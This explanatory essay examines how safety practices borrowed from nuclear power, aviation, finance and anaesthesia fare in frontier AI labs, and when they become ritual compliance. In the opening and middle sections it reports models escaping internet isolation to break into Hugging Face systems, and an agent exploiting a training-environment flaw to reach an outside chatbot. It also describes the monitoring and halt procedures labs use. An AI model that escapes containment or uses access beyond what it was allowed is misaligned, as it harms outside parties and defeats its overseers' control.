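# What conditions let safety practices transfer successfully into frontier AI development

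## Safety practices that AI labs have borrowed and what counts as a successful transfer

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people in the field call them labs. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the less precise test of whether a system matches or exceeds the most advanced ones.

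In the 2020s, AI labs began deliberately borrowing safety practices from older industries, including written safety arguments from nuclear power, incident reports from aviation, and audits from finance. Brundage and colleagues want the field to import best practices quickly from more mature industries, but in the same summary they worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". In earlier transfers between fields, some practices cut deaths (anaesthesia is the usual example), while others became little more than paperwork.

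Labs manage three main kinds of hazard: misuse, misaligned behaviour and loss of control. Misuse is when a person gets a model's help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Misaligned behaviour is when the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the examples of deception, unauthorised access and reward hacking, which means collecting a high score in training without achieving what the developers wanted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The best-known accident so far, which involved no harm on that scale, happened in July 2026 during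 an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models got round the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

### Safety frameworks

Labs bring most of the borrowed practices into their daily work through a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The lab decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and how to test for them. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the lab must have the specified safeguards in place before it continues. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies, and Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of three of them, found that they set conditions for halting development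 and deployment if a developer's safeguards fell short.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. The company does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, while Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal councils.

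OpenAI has changed its rule for when to halt development. Under the first version of its framework, it could continue developing only models whose risk, after safeguards, scored "high" or below (OpenAI, 2025). By July 2026, the rule for a model at Critical was to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). As quoted, the newer rule depends on whether the company has specified the protections it needs, rather than on how much risk remains after safeguards.

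OpenAI soon applied the threshold. On 7 August 2026 the company judged that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached Critical for hacking ability. Eleven days later it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level, and required stronger safeguards. The threshold therefore affected OpenAI's decisions, but it is hard to say how much of the slowdown it caused, because OpenAI also cites the recent Hugging Face break-in as a reason.

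Fortune calls OpenAI's Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, but adds that the EU's AI Act requires frontier labs to adopt a policy of this kind. OpenAI therefore keeps two documents. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its practice, and the Frontier Governance Framework as the public account of how it meets European and Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI defined the risk tiers in both documents.

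### The borrowed practices

The source of a transfer is the field a practice comes from, and the host is the field that adopts it. The table lists six practices with their main sources. Each date marks an early publicly recorded adoption, but another lab may have adopted the practice earlier without disclosing it.

| Practice | Source | Early adoption by a lab | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil | Anthropic, promise of an "affirmative case" on misalignment; OpenAI, before major training runs | By 2025; September 2026 |
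| Incident reporting | Aviation | OpenAI, published response plan with external reporting | May 2026 |
| Red teaming | Military exercises, computer security | OpenAI, outside testers for the image generator DALL·E 2 | 2022 |
| Independent audit | Financial accounting | OpenAI, outside tests of GPT-4 (well short of an audit) | 2023 |
| Capability thresholds with required safeguards | Biological laboratories | Anthropic, first safety framework | September 2023 |
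| Halt authority | Car manufacturing, offshore oil | Anthropic, written promise to pause | September 2023 |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On the September date in the table, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had begun writing safety cases before major training runs, as 李 reported in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*. Two weeks later, OpenAI was more guarded in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calling them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

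Incident reporting means recording failures and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) so that others can learn from them. Under its governance framework, OpenAI sorts possible incidents by severity, looks for the root cause and then checks whether any law requires a report to the authorities. By November 2026, any employee could also propose an incident for public disclosure, with the Safety Advisory Group settling disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞. Labs lack the common system that airlines have. In September 2026, OpenAI was still calling for shared reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

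In red teaming, a group plays the attacker to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. AI labs have adopted the practice more easily than the others they borrowed, probably because software companies already did it. Labs have also changed how they do it. For example, OpenAI now has teams of its own strongest models try to break out of its research environment.

Independent audit has transferred the least. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They set out four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and judge the top two not yet feasible. The table's 2023 entry is for outside testing of a finished model, which leaves out most of the evidence an auditor would want, such as governance records and interviews with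 staff. Labs made further commitments on audit in 2026.

Capability thresholds have a fairly exact precedent in biosafety levels. Biologists grade their laboratories from one to four by the danger of the organisms inside, and each grade has its own equipment and procedures. Anthropic borrowed this scheme to grade AI models in its framework.

Halt authority is the power to stop work that looks unsafe, regardless of the schedule. On some car assembly lines, any worker can stop the line by pulling a cord. At OpenAI, senior leaders hold this authority, at least for training runs. Under guidelines from September 2026, each senior leader who reviews a run's safety case can veto the run, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

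### Three tests of a transfer

All of this shows that labs have adopted practices, in some cases only on paper. Adoption is the easiest part of a transfer to see and the least informative. A successful transfer has to pass three tests:

1. The host adopts the practice.
2. The practice changes what people do.
3. Harm falls by more than it would have fallen anyway.

The last test depends on the secular trend, which is the change in harm that would have happened without the practice. Harm can fall because equipment and training improve or because the most dangerous firms close. A practice introduced during such a decline will look effective even if it does nothing.

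Suppose a lab copies near-miss reporting from the airlines. It writes a policy, puts a form on its internal website and trains all 1,000 of its engineers to use it. They file 300 reports in the first year, but nobody has the job of reading them, so the engineers keep setting up their experiments as before. Over the same period, serious containment failures drop from 20 per 10,000 experiments to 16, and the managers credit the form. But labs without a form had the same drop, because all the labs had bought the same improved isolation software. The practice passes the first test because the lab adopted it, but fails the other two because it didn't change how the engineers work and there is no sign that it reduced failures.

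The arithmetic behind that verdict is a standard one, which economists call difference in differences. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the rate of harm in the host before and after it adopts the practice, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ the rates over the same period in a comparison group that does not adopt it. The estimated effect is

$$E = (H_1 - H_0) - (C_1 - C_0).$$

A negative $E$ means that harm fell by more than the trend. In the invented lab, $E = (16 - 20) - (16 - 20) = 0$, although a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a 20% improvement. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the practice. If the adopters were already improving faster than the rest, the estimate overstates the practice's benefit.

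The second test guards against part of that error. If nobody's conduct changed, the practice can't have caused the fall, even if the dates line up. This test also needs different evidence, about what people did on a particular day when the practice required something of them.

Under rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, staff who receive a highest-priority alert about a model have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 20 September, an agent (a model working on a task by itself) used a flaw in its training environment to send questions to a chatbot on the outside internet. By the company's account, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its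 most capable models until 1 October.

That is decent evidence of changed behaviour, since people looked at the alert almost at once and the company gave up eleven days of work on its best models. But if this alert belonged to the highest class, the first stop came about two hours later than the August rule allowed. A faster shutdown system would have removed only some of the delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but that figure excludes the time taken to decide. The whole timeline also comes from the company that had the incident, so it can't establish how staff respond to alerts that never become public.

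Labs have very little evidence so far on the third test, whether a borrowed practice reduces harm, partly for reasons outside their control. The harms they most want to prevent are rare, and a count of zero both before and after a practice is adopted can't show whether it worked. Lesser events, such as containment failures, are more frequent, but a lab that improves its monitoring will find more of them and may appear to be getting worse. Comparison groups are also hard to find, since there are only a few labs and they copy one another within months. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from older industries, where people have counted deaths, infections and accidents for decades, sometimes both in places that adopted a practice and in places that didn't.

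### Six conditions

Six conditions recur in those histories as explanations of why one transfer passed all three tests and another stalled at the first.

- Fit with the hazard: the practice acts on the way that harm actually arises in the host.
- Visible results: the people who do the work can see, soon enough to care, whether the practice prevents harm.
- Professional ownership: those people regard the practice as their own standard and correct one another on it.
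- Authority to stop work: somebody can halt a job against the pull of schedule, cost and competition, and doesn't suffer for having done so.
- A party that pays for failure: an insurer, an owner or the company itself loses money when the practice fails, and so has a reason to check that it works.
- Enforcement by peers or outsiders: other firms, regulators or auditors can discover that a company has let the practice slide, and can impose a cost.

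The six conditions come from case histories in medicine, nuclear power, chemicals and other fields, and no source gives them as a settled list. Another reader of the same cases might combine the last two, since fines and insurance premiums both attach a financial cost to failure.

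## How a safety practice turns into ritual compliance

Ritual compliance occurs when an organisation performs and documents a safety practice but the practice doesn't affect the hazard. Sociologists developed much of the explanation in the 1970s and 1980s, using examples such as schools, hospitals and government agencies, and safety researchers have since described the same pattern on building sites. Deliberate deception plays a small part in most of these accounts. Typically, an organisation adopts a practice because others expect it to, and its staff then find ways to keep the practice from interfering with their work.

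### Adopting a practice for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, policies and written procedures, from what its staff do all day. Their account has four steps:

1. People come to expect certain structures of any responsible organisation, whether or not anyone has shown that the structures work.
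2. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, which attracts money and support and protects it from accusations of negligence.
3. The rules that come with the structures are general and the work is varied, so following the rules to the letter would often slow the work down or make little sense.
4. The organisation keeps the structures and lets staff do the work as they see fit.

The result is decoupling, a gap between formal policy and daily work. Meyer and Rowan's safety example is the No Smoking sign. An organisation needs these signs to avoid a charge of negligence, and in extreme cases to stop the state from closing the building, even if nobody enforces the ban.

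Decoupling can last a long time because both managers and their overseers help maintain it. Managers set vague goals, avoid collecting figures on results, and trust professionals to sort out the details. Boards and accrediting agencies accept credentials at face value because this keeps the relationship steadier than constant inspection would. Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly where results are hard to judge. It is much harder, for example, to check what a school has taught than to inspect a car. Safety is an extreme case because good safety work prevents accidents, and no one can observe an accident that was prevented.

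The 1977 paper is a theory with illustrations. It contains no measurements, and ends by proposing studies for others to run.

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, named three processes that make organisations in the same field grow alike. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises them as coercive copying, which comes from rules and dependence on others; mimetic copying, in which organisations imitate others when they are uncertain; and normative copying, which comes from professionalisation, as people with the same training bring the same methods to each employer.

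The spread of safety frameworks among AI companies fits this account fairly well. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that a year after Anthropic published the first framework, only four companies had one, but 13 more had promised one at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published theirs by December 2025. Public pledges, and later European law, put pressure on companies to write a framework. Nobody knew what a good one looked like, so the existing ones were attractive models, and METR circulated a list of components that every framework should have.

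Companies copy good practices too, so none of this shows that the frameworks are empty. Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that organisations converge more than they diverge. Meyer and Rowan expected firms in one industry to look alike on paper but work quite differently. If they are right, we can learn almost nothing about what goes on inside the companies by counting published frameworks.

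### Following a policy that achieves nothing

A less obvious form of decoupling occurs when staff follow a policy that does nothing to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this means–ends decoupling and distinguished it from policy–practice decoupling, where staff don't follow the policy. They argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential of the two, because demands for transparency push organisations to do what their policies say. Of the three tests of a transfer, policy–practice decoupling fails the test of changed behaviour, while means–ends decoupling can pass that test and still fail the test of reduced harm.

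At many construction firms, for example, staff carefully track the total rate of recordable injuries, most of them minor, as company policy requires. The firms treat this rate as a guide to the risk of serious injury, but the evidence doesn't support that assumption, according to *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), an article from AIHS, an Australian safety institute.

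Bromley and Powell list three consequences of means–ends decoupling: internal structures grow more complex, the organisation is always reforming itself, and resources shift away from its main goals. All three come from trying to monitor work whose results are hard to see.

Audits can make ritual compliance worse. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. They ask whether a procedure exists, whether someone signed the form, and whether a manager reviewed the signatures. A company can then pass by keeping good records of controls that do little. Such audits may well get staff to follow a policy, but they can't show whether the policy works.

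Inspectors have practical reasons for checking documents instead of watching the work. In a talk to Australian safety inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), Drew Rae described roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even people from the company have to phone the supervisor to find out where a crew is, so no visitor sees how the crew works when the supervisor is away. Documents are always available. In *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), one contractor said that four or five external auditors reviewed its safety system in a year. The auditors disagreed about what the system should contain, and the firm kept rewriting it to satisfy them.

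Even for respected practices, it is hard to rule out means–ends decoupling, in which people carry out a practice but it doesn't achieve its purpose. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer, although almost every safety-critical industry uses them. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in 2006 after its safety case was completed, but one loss can't establish how well safety cases work in general.

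### Safety work and safety clutter

Safety researchers have terms for these gaps. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines safety work as what an organisation does mainly to manage safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. It divides safety work into four kinds. A critical blog post, *Smoke Screen Safety*, briefly defines each kind, and the table adds examples.

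| Kind of safety work | Purpose | On a building site | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirming that safety matters | A short talk about safety to open a meeting | The same, at a staff meeting |
| Demonstrated | Proving safety to outsiders | A written method statement for the client | A published safety report |
| Administrative | Setting and following rules | Keeping the risk register up to date | Logging test results against capability thresholds |
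| Physical | Changing the work environment | Fitting a guard rail | Cutting a training environment off from the internet |

Physical safety work acts on the hazard directly, while the other kinds depend on a chain of causes. A safety induction, for instance, helps only if new workers remember it, if they act differently on site because of it, and if those changes make the work safer. Rae told the inspectors that such links certainly exist, but that it is very hard to say what a particular risk assessment changed.

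Rae and Provan argue that because the safety of work is so hard to measure, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Safety officers' jobs reflect this. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrate on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and that physical safety work is organisationally difficult for them. They often couldn't state an objective for a task they were doing.

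Safety work that adds nothing to the safety of work tends to pile up. Researchers call the pile safety clutter. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, explain the three mechanisms that produce it:

- Duplication is several activities doing the same job. An employers' representative told Lim and colleagues that method statements had grown to 60 or 90 pages and nobody read them, so firms added a short hazard card that covered the same ground.
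- Generalisation is applying a rule beyond the place where it makes sense, such as holding office staff to the protocols for high-risk field work.
- Over-specification is describing a simple task in so much detail that the description becomes a burden. David Provan came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

Clutter accumulates because adding a rule is easier than removing one. Accidents and complaints prompt new requirements, but few events prompt anyone to remove them. Lim and colleagues heard about a company that installed live tracking in its vehicles but still required the paper journey form that the tracking had replaced. Labs have reason to watch for this. OpenAI introduced several new rules and review steps within weeks of its 2026 incidents, and it is too early to know which it will still need in five years.

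Raheemy and colleagues ran three focus groups and observed work on 11 building sites. They distinguish pure clutter, which has little value in any form, from conditional clutter, which would be useful if it were better designed or delivered. Three of their four families of clutter are conditional, so the remedy will often be to redesign a practice rather than scrap it. Clutter plausibly causes harm by taking time that supervisors could spend on dangerous tasks and by teaching workers to fill in forms without thinking. But Raheemy and colleagues concede that nobody has yet established a causal link to serious injuries, and Lim and colleagues add that the effects of removing clutter are untested.

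### Fraud, honest failure and normalisation of deviance

Ritual compliance is easy to confuse with other ways a practice fails. Suppose a lab requires staff to review every alert about a model trying to leave its test environment. The review is ritual if staff open each alert and file an accurate note, but nobody with the power to stop a job ever reads the notes. It is fraud if they log reviews they never did. It is an honest failure if they investigate each alert properly but the detector misses the escapes that matter, provided they fix the detector when they find out.

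In ritual compliance, every document may be true and everyone may mean well, whereas fraud requires somebody who knows the record is false. Meyer and Rowan thought that the confidence people show in such systems is "in no way fraudulent". Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. They found that where companies responded to outside pressure locally, without coordination across the firm, some separated policy from practice on purpose and others drifted into it.

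Ritual is harder to distinguish from honest failure, because means–ends decoupling usually begins as an honest attempt. It becomes ritual when people continue the practice but stop checking whether it works.

Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. In the lab, the same alert might sound every day for a month without consequence until staff stop treating it as a warning. *Out of this world*, a paper on safety in surgery, recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study of hospitals, describes a clinician who moved to a new hospital and thought its process for obtaining blood for transfusion was oddly loose, but after a while accepted it as the way things were done there.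 In such cases the working standard slips, whereas under ritual compliance the standard can stay as strict as ever, and staff can meet it in full, with no effect on the hazard. The two can also occur together, for instance when staff record a warning on a weekly form and then forget about it.

### Two labs with identical safety reports

Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, have each released 12 models and published a 40-page safety report in the same format before every release. At Alder, managers delayed two releases and withdrew a feature from a third because of what they read in the reports. Birch released every model on the date its sales team had chosen before testing began. Someone who read all 24 reports could not tell which lab had acted on them.

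The evidence that would distinguish ritual compliance from a working safety practice is inside the companies. It includes dated drafts, minutes of release meetings, what happened to each recommendation, and interviews with the people who signed. One can derive four signs of ritual compliance from that evidence.

- The decision comes before the evidence. Birch fixed its launch dates first and its staff wrote the reports to meet them.
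- Nobody has stated in advance which result would change the decision, so any result is compatible with going ahead.
- Nobody uses the report. The managers who approve it can't explain its findings, and no later decision refers to it.
- The lab counts finished reports and never checks whether its reviews catch real problems.

Outsiders can sometimes look for the second sign in a published policy, but wording is a weak guide to what a company will do. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorted the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether they require, encourage or allow an action, and reached the conclusion in its title. OpenAI still halted some of its training twice in 2026, and a strictly worded policy could just as easily go unused.

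The third sign may become more common as AI takes over more of the labs' own research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if the approver understands the system. It also reports a significant fall in the rate of human review comments in open-source AI research projects. This decline is a reason to question approvers, but it doesn't prove that they have stopped paying attention, because cleaner code could also explain it.

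"The reports have never changed a decision" is missing from the list on purpose. Consider a third lab, Cedar, whose 12 reports changed nothing because its models really were safe enough. On that measure Cedar looks just like Birch. How much the record tells us depends on how often a working review ought to change something. If it would change a fraction $p$ of decisions, and the releases are independent, the chance of no changes in $n$ releases is

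$$(1-p)^n.$$

If one release in 20 deserves a change, a lab with a working review has a 54% chance of making no changes across 12 releases ($0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$). A lab with a purely ritual review is certain to make none, so a record of 12 unchanged releases less than doubles the odds that the review is ritual. If three releases in ten deserve a change, the working review's chance of making none falls to about 1.4%, and the same record multiplies the odds that the review is ritual by about 72.

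The signs are a better guide than a bare record of whether reviews changed releases. Cedar left its launch dates open until the results arrived, wrote down beforehand which scores would stop a release, and has managers who can explain what they read. Its development logs may also show that engineers fixed faults early because they knew a review was coming. If so, the review reduced the hazard without ever changing a release.

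Cedar has more trouble with the fourth sign. If no serious problem has ever come up, its history can't show that the reviewers would catch one. The lab could test this by giving the reviewers a model with a deliberately hidden fault, without telling them, and seeing whether they find it and whether managers then hold the release. Passing that test would be better evidence than another dozen uneventful launches, though a planted fault may be easier to find than a real one.

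A lab that knows these signs can also imitate them, for example by writing down a threshold that it never expects a model to reach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development costs so much that companies are strongly tempted to comply superficially. The signs are therefore most useful to an auditor who can see internal records and question staff without notice.

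### What ritual is good for

Some of the same researchers defend ritual. Rae and Provan argue that an organisation that did no safety work could not convince outsiders it was doing enough, and so could not carry on its business. Rae said he had never met anyone who seriously believed that a "safety moment", the short talk that opens a meeting, makes people safer. He still saw a point in it, because managers give safety their full attention for those five minutes and spend the rest of the meeting trading it off against other goals. Meyer and Rowan left open the possibility that ceremony makes organisations more effective in the long run, because it commits people to act in good faith.

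Repetition can also maintain a skill or a norm between emergencies. *How to be a very safe maternity unit*, a study of the unit at Southmead in England, describes regular training days that also celebrated the unit's achievements. The researchers thought the days helped staff identify with the unit and take responsibility for safety. But the days also taught practical skills, so Southmead is better evidence that useful training can include ceremony than that ceremony is useful on its own.

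A rule that everybody has ignored can also help safety staff. An engineer who wants to delay a launch is in a stronger position if she can point to a policy the company has already signed. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the framework already required stronger safeguards, so nobody had to win that argument from scratch during the launch.

These benefits depend on the ritual taking little time and effort, and on nobody mistaking it for protection. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) conjectures that layers of oversight can weaken control by spreading authority over so many committees that none of them firmly controls the work. The risk of false reassurance is easier to see. A dull safety talk wastes five minutes, but a board or regulator may rely on a ritual safety report when allowing a dangerous release.

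## Anaesthesia as the standard success story

Writers on safety cite anaesthesia more often than any other field as one that successfully borrowed safety practices. A general anaesthetic leaves a patient unconscious and often unable to breathe unaided, so the anaesthetist has to keep oxygen flowing throughout the operation. If the supply fails, brain damage can follow within minutes. The US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* credited the field with cutting deaths from two in 10,000 anaesthetics to one in 200,000 to 300,000, a 40- to 60-fold reduction. *Patient Safety It's in Our Heritage* repeats the claim to an audience of American anaesthetists. Anaesthetists certainly changed how they work, but there is dispute over how far deaths fell and how much of the fall came from the borrowed practices.

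### From aviation to the operating theatre

Anaesthesia's borrowing began with the critical-incident technique, in which a researcher asks people to describe specific events in their work that went wrong or nearly did, records the circumstances, and looks for patterns. A later commentary, *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies*, notes that investigators had already used it in aviation and elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues (1978) applied it to anaesthesia in *Preventable anesthesia mishaps*, collecting descriptions of 359 preventable incidents from 47 interviews with anaesthetists at one teaching hospital. Most (82%) involved human error, such as picking up the wrong syringe, changing a gas flow by accident or failing to notice that a breathing hose had come loose. Outright equipment failure accounted for only 14%, although poorly designed equipment contributed to many of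 the human errors.

Earlier researchers had mostly counted deaths. Cooper's team studied how errors happened whether or not anyone was harmed, which gave them hundreds of cases from a single hospital. Because the method depends on what people remember and are willing to admit, it can't show how often incidents happen, but it can help researchers decide where to look for problems.

Harvard's anaesthesia departments acted next, partly because the hospitals' malpractice insurer was asking which accidents they could have prevented. A committee went through past claims and incidents and decided that closer monitoring of patients would have prevented many of the worst. Eichhorn, Cooper and Cullen (1986), in *Standards for patient monitoring during general anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, set out the rules that all nine teaching hospitals had adopted the year before:

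- An anaesthetist stays in the room throughout.
- The anaesthetist measures blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and keeps a continuous trace of the heart's electrical activity on display.
- The anaesthetist monitors breathing and circulation continuously, using at least one method from a list for each.
- Every anaesthesia machine has an oxygen analyser, and an alarm sounds if the hose comes off while a machine is breathing for the patient.

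Insurance records from around the country showed that in many accident cases nobody had been doing even the basic monitoring, though most anaesthetists would have said they already did nearly everything the rules required. The committee therefore made the rules mandatory, after consulting the people who would have to follow them, and included exceptions for unusual circumstances. Eichhorn and colleagues wrote that resistance was "anticipated but not seen". The threat of outside control may have helped. According to a 1987 newsletter summary of their paper, doctors were used to deciding things for themselves, and governments and payers were threatening to impose rules if the profession wrote none.

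The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in 1986. John Eichhorn had chaired the Harvard group and was also secretary of the society's new standards committee, as he recounts in *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation* (2025). The society later added two newer devices to the standards, the pulse oximeter and the capnograph. No American regulation required any of this, yet virtually all anaesthetists in the country came to follow the standards, according to Islam and Auerbach's evidence review, *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*.

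The practice therefore passes the test of changed behaviour, though not perfectly. When David Gaba, an anaesthetist at Stanford, wrote *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (2000), he was still hearing reliable accounts of paralysed patients left with no anaesthetist in the room, some at reputable hospitals.

### What the devices do

Until the 1960s, anaesthetists monitored patients with a blood pressure cuff, a heart trace, a stethoscope and their own observation, none of which measured oxygen in the blood. A patient whose oxygen is falling eventually turns blue, but by then the level has already dropped a long way.

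A pulse oximeter measures blood oxygen saturation through the skin. A clip on the finger shines red and infrared light through the tissue. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions depending on whether it has oxygen attached. The device isolates the absorption that changes with each heartbeat, which comes from blood in the arteries. It then converts the ratio between the two wavelengths into a percentage, using a calibration against blood samples. Healthy readings are in the high nineties. *Pulse oximetry* (Jubran, 2015) reports an average error below 2 percentage points when the true value is 90% or more, and larger errors below that.

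A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out and displays it as a curve that rises and falls with each breath. If the breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe, or a hose has come off, the curve goes flat within a few breaths.

A capnograph usually warns of a breathing failure before an oximeter does, because the patient's lungs and blood hold a reserve of oxygen. In one experiment that Jubran describes, researchers stopped anaesthetised patients' breathing, and a finger oximeter took 100 seconds to show oxygen saturation falling to 90%. When they restarted ventilation, the reading took 29 seconds to return to 100%. Even the oximeter therefore leaves an anaesthetist some time to find the fault, and it shows within half a minute whether the fix has worked.

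Some evidence suggests that the two devices catch serious accidents. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anaesthetists reviewed 1,175 closed malpractice claims and judged whether extra monitoring would have prevented each injury. They concluded that the oximeter and capnograph together could be expected to help prevent injuries and deaths. But the reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes it easy to believe that a warning would have saved the patient.

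Anaesthetists also adopted equipment that makes certain errors physically impossible. An anaesthesia machine takes in several gases, and a patient who gets nitrous oxide (laughing gas) from the oxygen line can suffocate. Manufacturers therefore give each gas its own shape of connector, so a hose or cylinder won't fit in the wrong place. This safeguard can hardly become mere paperwork, because it works even when the person connecting the hose isn't paying attention, but it only prevents connecting a gas to the wrong inlet.

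Simulators came later and prepare teams for emergencies that a doctor may meet only once or twice in a career. A team treats a computer-controlled mannequin that stops breathing or has a severe allergic reaction. Instructors can repeat the same crisis for different teams and let an error run to its conclusion, whereas in a real operation a senior doctor would have to step in. Anaesthetists designed most of the early simulators and the courses that used them. Gaba, who earned royalties on simulator technology, acknowledged in 2000 that only a tiny minority of anaesthetists had access to advanced simulation training, so such training can't explain much of any improvement before then.

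### Why anaesthetists moved first

Gaba gives three reasons why anaesthetists took up safety before other doctors did. As the work became more technical, it attracted people with engineering backgrounds, who knew how aviation and other hazardous industries handled risk. In the 1970s and 1980s, a malpractice insurance crisis got the attention of ordinary practitioners as well as their leaders. The third reason, which Gaba thought perhaps the most important, is that several of those leaders were willing to admit in public that anaesthesia was less safe than it should be, and to say that doctors could study the problem like any other medical problem.

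Gaba also thinks the nature of the work makes anaesthetists cautious by temperament. A surgeon can weigh a death against the benefit the operation might have brought, but an anaesthetic cures nothing, so an anaesthetist has nothing to weigh against a death it causes.

The explanation is plausible, but it comes from looking back at one success. Gaba doesn't compare anaesthesia with a specialty that had the engineers and the insurance crisis and still failed to improve, so it is hard to tell which of his reasons mattered. He and Eichhorn also helped bring about the success they describe.

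Ellison Pierce, a past president of the ASA, was the leader who did most to organise the effort. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes how Pierce and a small team set up several bodies in the mid-1980s, including the society's committee on standards and its Closed Claims Project, which studies finished malpractice cases. The best known is the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which dates from late 1985. Its stated mission is that no patient shall be harmed by anaesthesia care.

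The foundation is separate from the professional society, which also has to protect its members' incomes and status. This separation let the foundation bring together groups that disagreed about money and politics but agreed about safety. It sent a quarterly newsletter to every anaesthetist and nurse anaesthetist in the United States, and it paid for research that ordinary funding bodies would probably have turned down. In 13 years it spent about $1.5 million on grants, which led directly or indirectly to 159 publications, at under $10,000 each.

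Gaba, who was the foundation's secretary when he wrote, thinks the publications mattered less than the people the grants supported. The grants allowed some anaesthetists to make a career of studying safety, and they could publish in the profession's journals and speak at its meetings as colleagues. From 1987 these researchers also applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex systems, and in 1990 the foundation and the US Food and Drug Administration held a workshop for anaesthetists and experts on human error.

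### How far deaths fell

The best-known evidence that the Harvard standards worked comes from Harvard. Eichhorn (1989), in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, reviewed the cases the nine hospitals reported to their insurer from 1976 to 1988. In more than a million anaesthetics, he found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. He judged eight of them preventable, because the patient had not been getting enough air or oxygen. Only one of the 11 accidents happened after the hospitals adopted the standards in mid-1985.

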